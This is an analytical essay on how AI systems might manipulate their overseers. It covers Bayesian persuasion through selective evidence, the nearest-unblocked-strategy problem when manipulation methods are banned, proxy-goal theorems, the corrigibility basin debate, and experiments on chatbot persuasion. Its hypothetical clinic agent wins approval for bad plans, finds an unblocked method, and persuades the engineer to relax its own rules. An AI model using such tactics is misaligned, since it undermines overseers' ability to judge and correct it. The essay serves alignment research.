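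Asking for her consent beforehand would not protect her either. Suppose, as in the original example, that her uncertainty about the second option follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She would then estimate that learning the option's exact value is worth about 0.08 to her, because the option might be worth less than 1, in which case she would be glad to have found out. She would sensibly agree to look at the data, but looking would leave her worse off by about twice what she expected to gain.

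Requiring balanced evidence would solve this case, because her ranking would never reverse if she saw equally many results from both options and they matched the true averages. That requirement is harder to apply when nobody has listed the options, or when the omitted evidence concerns risks the listener has never heard of. She would also discover the mistake if she could choose repeatedly, because about three disappointing results from the first option would make her switch back to the second. The engineer at the clinic can't correct her mistake this way, because she can't restore the old backups after the agent deletes them.

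The reader who proposed the example would call it manipulation if someone did it on purpose. A friend who had data on only one option would do the same damage without manipulating anyone. The difference is why the speaker chose those facts, and a listener can't tell that from the facts alone.

### A rational listener who knows what the speaker wants

The person choosing between the options never asks why she is seeing data on only one of them. A more careful listener would ask and allow for the speaker's motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a listener who does this perfectly. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, knows that the speaker wants to influence her, and knows exactly how he chose what evidence to gather.

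In their example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. She wants a just verdict and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

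If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The remaining 4/7 of the innocent are cleared beyond doubt. A result that points to guilt then has probability

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of that comes from guilty defendants. The judge correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. In 100 such cases, with 30 guilty defendants and 70 innocent ones, the results are as follows.

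| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor doubles his convictions without saying anything false, hiding any result or deceiving the judge. She reaches as many just verdicts as she would with no evidence at all. A complete investigation would have given her 30 more, but because of the prosecutor's choice of tests she gets none of that benefit.

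The same thing could happen at the clinic without a slanted report. In the earlier figures, the plan has a 0.3 chance of being good, a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −1, so the engineer should approve if the probability that the plan is good is at least 0.5. Suppose the agent designs a test of the new database that all good plans and 3/7 of bad ones pass, explains to her exactly how it works, and reports the result. She approves when the plan passes, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and the expected value to the clinic is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Her careful reasoning avoids the expected loss of 0.36 from the slanted report, but a thorough test would have given the clinic an expected gain of 0.3.

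This would count as manipulation under few of the accounts. Nothing is hidden, the engineer is under no pressure, and she believes exactly what the evidence supports. It is also doubtful that anyone has subverted her judgement. A restriction could therefore prevent everything that most definitions count as manipulation and still allow an AI system to get approval for bad plans by controlling what evidence exists. The obvious remedy is for overseers to choose the tests themselves, but this works only if they know enough to choose well.

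#### How much depends on the assumptions

The judge's rationality does limit what the prosecutor can achieve. Her beliefs after seeing the evidence must, on average, equal her belief before it, which is a 0.3 probability of guilt. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, he can obtain convictions at most 0.3/t of the time. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 would convict in at most a third of cases, slightly more than the 30% she would convict if she knew the truth.

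The prosecutor must also know the judge's standard. If he aims for a 0.5 probability of guilt and she privately requires 0.6, she acquits everyone. The economist Robertson studies a judge who gives a wrongful conviction more weight than a just verdict. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can gain even when her aversion to wrongful conviction is extreme, provided he does not underestimate it. Being hard to predict may therefore give overseers some protection, but an AI system that has seen thousands of their approvals and refusals could probably estimate their standards closely.

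The size of the gain depends on the prosecutor's ability to commit to an investigation and to reporting its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that without this ability he would never gain more and might gain less. The gain also depends on the judge's decision being all or nothing. If her response rose in exact proportion to the probability of guilt, no choice of evidence would change it on average, because her average belief can't change. Permission prompts usually offer a yes-or-no choice, which favours the persuader.

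The judge is exactly undecided when she convicts, so even a weak independent check after an unfavourable result would also improve her verdicts. But more advisers do not always help. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), a listener can be worse off with more speakers or better outside information if disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, because each speaker may then reveal less when others are likely to reveal something. An AI system may therefore disclose less if its overseer also asks a second system for its opinion.

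### Whether the concept rests on a mistake about free will

In both examples, we can say what went wrong because the person's goal, the larger reward or the just verdict, stays fixed. If the influence changes what she wants, it is harder to say what went wrong. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the ordinary concept of manipulation gives no clear answer in such cases because it depends on a false picture of how people make decisions.

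Byrnes begins with how people understand one another. Someone watching a man with a cup of coffee can't predict each movement of his hand, but can predict that he will drink the coffee, and so says that he wants it. According to Byrnes, people intuitively treat such a want as having no earlier cause. To decide who is responsible for an action, they trace it back to the person whose free will started it. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the action to Bob and say that he manipulated her. They would say the same if he somehow made her want to press it.

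People's wants have causes. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people want food, and their upbringing and surroundings affect what else they want. People can usually ignore these causes because they don't know them in detail, but an advanced AI system might know many of them. The more accurately it could predict how a person's wishes would respond to each thing it might say, the less sense it would make to ask whether that person's decision really began with them. Byrnes expects advanced systems to end up with concepts that match the world as it is, so he doubts that a rule based on the idea of decisions beginning with the person would keep restraining them.

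He also thinks the choice of word partly reflects approval, since people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who are good at changing others' wishes rarely see themselves as manipulators, and he points out that the famous self-help book uses the word "influence" in its title, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system with a rule against manipulation could similarly classify any influence it used as helpful advice.

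Influence can change what people approve of. A brainwashed person is glad afterwards to have been brainwashed, so Byrnes says the judgement should come beforehand. Even this may not be enough over a long period. A system could shift a society's norms by small steps, each acceptable to people at the time, until they approved of something they would have rejected at the start.

Byrnes works on AI systems with motives modelled on human ones, and he fears that their wish to respect such norms would slowly give way to their other goals. He reviews the technical proposals he knows of and finds none that separates good influence from bad in the way he needs. He suspects, though he presents this as a guess, that manipulation has no "True Name", a term he takes from the researcher John Wentworth for a definition robust enough to build into an AI system's goals.

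### Defining manipulation without free will

Some readers replied that the concept of manipulation doesn't need free will. One described two parties with different preferences. The first says false or partly true things that predictably give the second false beliefs, and the second acts on those beliefs to the first's benefit. This description doesn't require a decision without a cause. Others pointed out that a thermostat can control the temperature without any mysterious will, and that many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think people can choose freely even if everything they do has causes.

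This seems right about deception, and Byrnes partly accepts it. He answers that a vague everyday concept may have a precise counterpart that covers many of the same cases, and that he discussed free will mainly to show why people should not assume a good definition exists. But the reader's description applies only when someone has a false belief. The judge and the engineer with the test have none, and a person whose wishes have changed may have none either.

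Max Harms, another alignment researcher, suggested separating people's plans from their basic values. An AI system may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not tell him harrowing stories about pigs' suffering to change how much he cares about them. This distinction considerably weakens the argument when applied to everyday oversight. The engineer already wants to keep the clinic's records safe, and the question is only whether the report helps her do so. The distinction is less useful for decisions about what people should value, where a true story about pigs might count as information or as pressure. Byrnes also has no idea how to give the kind of AI system he studies a goal this abstract.

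Another proposed test for manipulation is whether the outcome depends on the listener. If an AI system aims to make everybody like pink ponies, its conversations will end with people liking them, whatever they cared about beforehand. If it is giving advice, the outcome will vary with the person. This test works quite well for matters of taste but badly for matters of fact, because a good mathematics teacher also leads every student to the same answer. Honest speakers can also expect this kind of agreement in advance. Kartik and colleagues prove that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to his own view. A system that expects better-informed people to come to share its opinion is therefore not showing a sign of manipulation, but a manipulator could offer the same excuse.

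### Whether a natural definition might exist

The reader who proposed the two-option example also objected to Armstrong's pessimism, arguing that failed attempts to define manipulation show only that those attempts failed, and that it is very hard to prove no definition could succeed. The logic is plainly correct. Replying to similar criticism, Byrnes says everyone can be confident that socks can be precisely defined, even if nobody has done it, but he sees no reason for the same confidence about manipulation. In any case, developers who want to restrict a system now can't use a definition nobody has found, even if one exists.

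Wentworth has a more positive reason for expecting a natural concept of non-manipulation. A general intelligence probably solves hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the parts working on others, but a mind whose parts kept doing this would never finish anything complicated. So any mind that works must have some way of stopping its parts from subverting one another. Wentworth guesses that different minds would tend to arrive at the same way, in which case there is such a concept to discover.

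Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts in this sense. Someone looking at a large painting can focus on only one area at a time, but still interprets that area in light of the whole. Someone drying a sweater before going out remembers that she wants to look nice, so she doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of their larger purpose when absorbed in a small task. Byrnes replies that they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

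Wentworth calls his own argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it doesn't show what the concept would be. It may also not apply to people and AI systems. The parts of one mind serve the same larger goal, and a part that harms the others harms the whole, but an AI system and its overseer may have no shared goal. Each part of a mind also has a definite task that another part could avoid interfering with, whereas people are often still working out what they want.

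Abram Demski offered his concept of legitimacy as a better starting point. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that a legitimate way for their wishes to change. Byrnes agrees that the word is useful for describing the complicated mix of things people want from dealing with AI systems, but he does not think it supplies a True Name. Demski also expects legitimacy to be complicated, so they disagree more about whether an AI system could learn a long definition than about whether a short one exists.

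### Testing what people have understood

Armstrong claimed that understanding is hard to measure, and one reader replied that teachers seem to manage. They do, and a similar method could help overseers. After the engineer read the migration report, they could ask her what she would do if the new database failed on its second day. If she said she would restore the old backups, it would be obvious that the slanted report had not told her what she needed to know, and nobody would have to define a slant to see this.

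Teachers, however, know the right answers and decide in advance what their students should learn. At the clinic, someone would have to think of the question about the second day. If the agent wrote the questions, it could leave that one out, and if it knew them in advance, it could prepare her for those and neglect everything else. Tests of understanding are probably most useful when people who know the subject write them independently of the system. They are of little use for judging whether an influence on someone's values was good, because there is no agreed list of answers.

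### Clear cases and people's own judgement

Even if no sharp line exists, some cases are easy to classify. Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, and a reader of Byrnes's post adds that someone who agrees to be influenced, by a therapist for example, is receiving guidance. But people who consent are predicting that they will welcome the changes, and they can be wrong. Another reader replies that plenty of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated.

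Perhaps people could settle the unclear cases themselves. Under this proposal, the user of an obedient AI system tells it not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report anything doubtful. A system that was fond of pink ponies would have to tell her that it had been presenting them in a flattering light, and she could tell it to stop. The proposal's defender accepts that some manipulative influence might still occur, but thinks people would still get a future they liked very much.

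A critic replies that the system would then be looking for whatever produces the most ponies without provoking an objection from her. It might lead her not to ask the awkward question, or arrange for someone else to ask the questions. At each stage she might honestly say that nothing manipulative was happening, although she would have been horrified if someone had shown her at the start everything that would happen. The defender answers that a system that truly wanted to follow her instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid manipulating her, not to find ways around her objections. The proposal looks reasonable if the system has that motive, but developers would need to have already given it that motive. If the system had merely learned to avoid her objections, her silence would not be evidence that it hadn't manipulated her.

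## Why one missed method can undo a restriction

Developers who can't define manipulation can still restrict the manipulative methods they know about. Abram Demski expects such a restriction to be fragile, because the methods it misses may do as much harm on their own as all manipulative methods together. Whether he is right depends largely on how a system comes to use one method rather than another.

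### Ten methods and nine bans

Suppose exactly ten methods would make the engineer at the clinic more likely to approve a bad plan. Each raises the chance of her approval from 0.3 to 0.9, as the slanted report did. The developers know nine of them and block those nine completely.

Suppose an AI system has ten methods of manipulating the person who reads its reports, and its developers block nine of them. If the system picks a method at random for each report, and writes a plain report when that method is blocked, the restriction cuts manipulation by 90 per cent, from every report to one in ten. If the system instead looks for a method that works, it switches to the tenth and still manipulates the reader in every report.

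Training can turn the random system into the searching one. If the developers reward approved reports, the system has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting on the tenth method each time, so after t reports it has found it with probability

1 − 0.9ᵗ,

which is 65 per cent after ten reports and 99 per cent after 44. Once it has found the method, the rewards make it use the method more often. Blocking 999 methods out of 1,000 only delays this. The chance then reaches 99 per cent after about 4,600 reports, which is not many for a large training run.

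#### When some methods work better than others

A partial ban does more good if the methods differ in strength. Suppose the weakest raises the chance of approval to 0.36, the next to 0.42, and so on up to 0.90 for the strongest.

| Methods the developers ban | Chance of approval if the system picks at random | Chance of approval if it uses the best method left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.90 |
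| The nine weakest | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| The five strongest | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| The nine strongest | 0.31 | 0.36 |

A system that searches for the best way to manipulate will use the strongest method still available, so banning the nine weakest methods achieves nothing, while banning the five strongest halves what the system gains by manipulating. Developers who tested both bans on a system that picks methods at random would wrongly conclude that banning the nine weakest was slightly better.

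People probably ban the most obvious methods first, and some of those will be strong. But other methods may be strong because people don't recognise them and so can't discount them. The car customer could discount the salesman's flattery only once she saw what it was.

#### When searching is expensive

A ban also helps if it makes the remaining method take too much effort to find. Suppose again that the ten methods are equally strong, that an approval is worth 1 to the system, and that examining a method takes effort equal to c on the same scale. With no ban, the first method it examines works, so manipulation is worthwhile if c is below 0.6. With nine banned, it examines 5.5 methods on average to find the one that remains, so manipulation is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.11. The ban therefore deters any system for which c is between about 0.11 and 0.6.

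This protection wears off because a system that finds the tenth method can reuse it. Over a hundred reports, searching for that method benefits the system unless c is above about 11.

Bans work better when people watch for attempts to break them. If the system can only learn which methods work by trying them on the engineer, and she notices each failed attempt with probability 0.2, it finds the tenth method unnoticed 45 per cent of the time. If she notices half of the failed attempts, the figure falls to 20 per cent. A system that understands people well enough to predict what will work can avoid the failed attempts she might notice, so her watchfulness makes no difference.

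### The nearest unblocked strategy

The ten methods are easy to count because they are invented. Real methods often differ only by degrees, so almost any ban leaves something very similar permitted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, described this problem in the Arbital encyclopedia article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a system judges X to be the best action, and programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next best action is often whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

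The article tells the story of a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and advertising the drug. After the last patch, it goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and everyone is satisfied. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

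After each patch the system behaved well for a while, but only because it had not yet found the next option. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a banned behaviour probably scored highly, since the system was attempting it, so similar behaviours are likely to score well too. Researchers have seen something like this in training runs where filtering out bad conversations led to subtler tactics.

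Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem should recur:

- the system searches for whatever meets some criterion;
- the range of options is too rich for anyone to check every neighbour of a banned one;
- people can't specify exactly what they value in that range.

In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Nobody can check every report a system could give its overseer, and without an agreed definition of manipulation, nobody can say exactly which reports are acceptable. The last two conditions therefore hold for manipulation. Whether a system searches hard enough to meet the first depends on how people build and train it.

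Paul Christiano replied that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something subject to a makeshift penalty, because the design looks "totally doomed". He expected reasonable researchers to avoid designs that pursue an explicit goal, for instance by having the system do what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky answered that once someone worked out the details, such a system would probably also maximise over a rich range of options. Developers who reward a chatbot for good ratings and subtract points for recognisable manipulation would be using roughly the design that Christiano thought people were unlikely to build.

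### A theorem about goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The person gives the robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal until it can do no better.

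They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The numbers below follow from those rules and an invented starting point, assuming that none of the four can fall below 0.

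| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so designers who checked then would conclude that they had chosen a good proxy. After that, the system keeps raising the proxy by using up what the designers left out of it.

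The loss here is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The theorem concerns worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. Let U be the person's utility, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow a state s. The theorem's condition is that, for every level u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the state stays both possible and worth at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if incomplete proxies are ruinous in the following sense. Name any level of utility, however low, and any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it mentions but omits at least one. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to that level or below. Choosing different attributes for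 the proxy doesn't help, and neither does a different optimisation method.

#### Which assumptions hold for manipulation

In the case of manipulation, one attribute is the number of the agent's plans that the overseer approves, and ten others measure how free her judgement is from each of the ten methods. The developers know only nine of the methods, so their proxy rewards approvals and freedom from those nine but omits the tenth.

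The assumption that people want more of every attribute seems safe, since an overseer wants her judgement to be free from all ten methods. The condition on the set also seems plausible, because no number of extra approvals would make up for the approvals being meaningless.

The assumption of a trade-off is only partly correct. An agent can often win more approvals by making better plans, without impairing the overseer's judgement. Once it can't improve its plans any further, it can win more approvals only by impairing her judgement. In the clinic's figures, this happens at an approval rate of 0.3, because an overseer who judges correctly refuses the other 70 per cent of plans.

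The possible harm depends on what the overseer controls. The clinic can lose its records in a bad migration, which is serious but limited. If people lose the ability to correct a very capable system, there may be no practical limit to the harm.

The least certain assumption is that the system will optimise completely. The theorem describes what eventually happens when a robot pushes its proxy as high as possible. It doesn't predict how soon the losses begin, and a system that stopped partway could leave everyone better off, as the recommender would have if it had stopped at 20.

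### Why this error can prevent its own correction

The theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy. In practice, people notice when something is going wrong and adjust it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every step makes people better off if the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment and people update it before the robot has moved far. They also assume that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy.

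Manipulation is harder to correct than a fault such as a recommender reducing the diversity of its content. Engineers can still see that the content has narrowed, decide that they dislike it and change the goal. But an agent that manipulates its overseer damages the judgement she would use to notice the problem.

At the clinic, the agent might use the tenth method in a report about its own rules. It could propose that routine plans no longer need to list deletions on the first page, and correctly point out that this would save the engineer an hour a week. If she approves, the agent can again use one of the nine blocked methods. Anyone who looked at the records later would see that she had relaxed the restriction through the proper procedure.

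A missed method can go unnoticed for longer if it makes overseers less suspicious. In a hypothetical case, if overseers had a 1 in 5 chance each month of noticing the tenth method, they would find it after five months on average. If the method reduced that chance to 1 in 50 by making them less suspicious, they would take fifty months on average. In that time, the system may persuade them to lift some of the other bans.

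People the system has never influenced can still notice a problem. A second engineer who read the original plan without the agent's report might ask why the backups were being removed. But if every reviewer relies on the same system's summaries, the organisation has no such person, no matter how many reviewers it employs.

### The hope that a nearly right system helps to correct itself

Christiano's argument about corrigible systems offers a way around this problem. A system usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will persist. According to Christiano, a corrigible system instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even a rough model of her preferences includes her preference for a more accurate model. Systems that start out close to corrigible should therefore become more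 so, which is why he calls corrigibility a basin of attraction. He compares such a system to someone who can stumble without falling because they are walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

If Christiano is right, developers don't need to list all ten methods. A system that considers an action because it would mislead the overseer should easily predict that she would object. He thinks that recognising when someone is being misled is much easier than working out how to mislead them, and that the prediction should get easier as systems become more capable. A system that understood enough to discover the tenth method would then also be able to recognise that the method is off limits.

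He attaches several conditions to this. The system has to care about what the overseer wants now, including her wish to stay in control. A system that accepts correction only because it shares her long-term values would become her adversary if those values differed even slightly. He sets aside the danger that the part of the system that predicts her objections might fail in unfamiliar situations, though he thinks training it on deliberately difficult cases is the most plausible solution. He also accepts that some small changes would still make a system stop accepting correction, so the task is to build systems that are unlikely to change in those ways.

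Demski wants a similar argument for legitimacy. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he admits that listing illegitimate kinds of feedback can look like "a hopeless game of whack-a-mole". He hopes learning theory can guarantee that a system will be cautious when different interpretations of its training conflict. For example, a system that has seen nine forbidden methods could have learned to avoid only those nine, or to avoid any method that wins approval the overseer would withdraw if she understood the method. Both lessons rule out the nine, but only the second rules out a tenth method that wins approval in this way. A cautious system would notice the conflict and avoid the tenth method.

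#### How near is near enough

Anyone who argues that nearly legitimate systems become more legitimate has to define "nearly". *Legitimate Deliberation* asks for a measure of how good an approximation is, such that systems with a good enough score can't go catastrophically wrong, but Demski doesn't propose one. The share of manipulative methods a system avoids wouldn't work, because the searching system at the clinic avoided nine out of ten and still manipulated the engineer just as much.

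A simple model shows what a better measure would have to capture. Let x be the share of the overseers' decisions that manipulation determines. Suppose that manipulation would grow by 20 per cent a month if nobody opposed it, and that overseers with sound judgement would remove half of it each month. As manipulation spreads, fewer of their decisions are sound, so they remove only 0.5(1 − x). The share next month is then

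x(1.2 − 0.5(1 − x)).

The basin is the range below x = 0.6, where the overseers are winning and the share falls towards zero. A share of 0.5, for example, falls to 0.475 in the next month. Above 0.6 the overseers are losing and the share keeps rising, so a share of 0.7 reaches 0.735 a month later.

But the basin exists only because the overseers can recognise half of the manipulation. If they could remove less than 20 per cent of it even with perfectly sound judgement, x would grow from any starting point. For a method nobody recognises, the removal rate is close to zero, so there is no basin. This fits a guess by a reader of Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others.

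A small mistake in a system's goal may have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final one. Its proxy reward is large for the final goal but mistakenly includes a little for the intermediate one. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in a state that earns it almost nothing, so it scores better on average by staying at the intermediate goal. An overseer's approval is also an intermediate goal, since developers want it only as a step towards good plans.

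#### Whether correction would reach the hidden errors

Jeremy Gillen doubts that the process of correction would get far enough. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he imagines engineers who must build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks. After that they can learn nothing more from the lake tests, and they have to work out from theory what waves and salt will do. If they fixed only the faults that appeared on the lake, they would probably lose the ship.

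According to Gillen, people who train AI systems are in a worse position because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. A system that helps them look for faults is also mostly guessing about how it will behave in new conditions. And if it has a goal that its overseers would correct, it has an incentive to let them make certain mistakes.

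Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, but he bases this estimate on imagining in detail how systems might go wrong, which he admits could make him overestimate the risk. He also accepts that each fault people catch somewhat improves their chances. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Max Harms, who wants to train systems with corrigibility as their only goal and relies on the same basin argument, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially nobody had tested his proposal.

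Wei Dai raises a different problem, which is that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. For example, she may favour advisers who confirm what she already believes, or be careless with messages that an AI system has optimised to persuade her. A corrigible system would help her get what she wants, including the flattering advisers. To conclude that the result is good, we have to assume that people's values also correct themselves. If they do, other approaches to alignment would benefit just as much, and corrigibility would lose some of its special appeal.

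### When people disagree about legitimacy

The reader who told Demski that people hold conflicting notions of legitimacy doubts that the basin has a bottom. He thinks human values are a problem more because they are underdetermined than because they are fragile. People's preferences conflict with other people's and with their own at different times, and several ways of resolving these conflicts lead to quite different results. Legitimacy consists of preferences about how to resolve the conflicts, so it has the same problem.

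Suppose one of the clinic's trainers thinks it is acceptable for a report to describe what lost records would mean for a particular patient, because this helps the engineer understand the stakes. Another thinks such a story is emotional pressure. Each could train a system that sincerely tries to become more legitimate. The first system might tell more of these stories, and the second might stop mentioning patients. Each system would have corrected itself by the standard it started with, but each trainer would think the other's system had gone wrong.

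Demski intends a single notion of legitimacy that holds for everyone, which people and AI systems would keep learning together. The reader more modestly advises applying the notions of legitimacy we have, one step at a time, and choosing methods that we are confident will reach a stable result, while accepting that slightly different versions would reach a different one. *The limits of corrigibility* makes the related claim that strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, and that this matters more as a system's decisions become more powerful and longer-term.

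The objection is strongest where people are deciding what to value. It matters less for the migration report, because both trainers would agree that the agent should not hide the deletion of the backups. Several resting places might also be acceptable, as long as people in each could still recognise manipulation and object to it. But disagreement makes Demski's measure harder to find, because people need to agree on the target before they can agree on how close a system has come to it.

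### Reasons to worry less

The alarming results all assume a system that searches hard for whatever wins approval. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers don't have to build systems like that. He accepts that even slightly wrong long-term goals lead to terrible outcomes if a system optimises extremely hard for them. He wants systems that follow instructions safely, and thinks these can tolerate many more errors.

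Much of that tolerance comes from motives that apply to actions rather than outcomes. A system with such a motive against lying won't do something it judges to be a lie. It refuses to lie now even if this means it will tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. Carlsmith compares the accuracy such a system needs to that of software that recognises cats, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make.

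At the clinic, a system with this motive would refuse the nine methods it recognises as manipulation. It might sometimes use the tenth without realising it was manipulative, but refusing the other nine would not push it towards that one. As with the system that picks at random, covering 90 per cent of the methods would give roughly 90 per cent protection. A system that searched only weakly would fall somewhere in between, which is why Demski suggested quantilising rather than maximising.

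Carlsmith also relies on limiting what a system can do. The classic argument for alarm assumes that a system has so many ways to get what it wants that it can avoid any it has scruples about. If developers close off most of them, and the system expects to lose something by trying and failing, even moderate scruples may be enough to stop it. Limiting what a system can do works less well against manipulation than against stealing money or copying itself to another computer, because a system that reports to an overseer has to be able to write to her, and every method in this section requires only that.

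A system trained on approval could use the tenth method out of habit, even if it never searches for ways to win approval while it works, because its training was already such a search. The video feed in an earlier example likewise kept its viewer watching until two in the morning without aiming to. Motives about actions don't prevent a system from using the method unless it learned to recognise the method as an action it should refuse.

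Carlsmith concedes that some useful systems will have to pursue long-term results, such as making money for a company, and that this will put their scruples in tension with their task. Such a system might still find the nearest unblocked strategy, one that its scruples happen to allow. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that developers can make those scruples strong enough, and thinks that systems of intermediate ability could then help make their successors safe. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human systems to turn down chances to gain power over people.

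## How AI systems change people's judgement in experiments

The ten methods at the clinic were invented, but the evidence so far suggests that the real methods are also numerous and that not all of them look like tricks. AI systems have changed people's opinions by giving them a lot of facts, led them to wrong answers with confident arguments, steered their choices without using words, and agreed with their suspicions over dozens of messages.

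A typical experiment asks people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, has them talk to an AI system, and asks them again. The effect is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group, in percentage points. This difference measures persuasion, but it can't show that the conversation subverted anyone's judgement, because a person who learns something relevant ought to change her mind. To show manipulation, researchers need further evidence, such as responses to a question with a known right answer or signs that people couldn't tell good reasons from bad ones.

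### Large amounts of information

Facts change political opinions more than most rhetorical techniques do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

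The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. A fact-checking model, which mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it followed another strategy.

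The false claims don't seem to be why people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of true ones and start making false ones. If so, a perfectly enforced ban on false statements would leave much of this influence in place, at least on subjects where the model has plenty of true things to say.

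A system can also start persuading people with more claims, and less accurate ones, without being told to. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the model talking to the person wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change their opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models they tested. The effect of one small model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The selected replies contained more claims, and a slightly smaller share of them were accurate.

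Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations under those conditions contained about 22 claims each, of which nearly 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

Similar conversations can change how people feel about candidates in a real election. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models moved voters towards the candidate they liked less, and the effects were larger than researchers usually observe from video adverts. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

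According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a definition of manipulation as hidden influence would probably not cover this case. Some of the models' claims were inaccurate even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the inaccuracies to imbalances in what the models "know".

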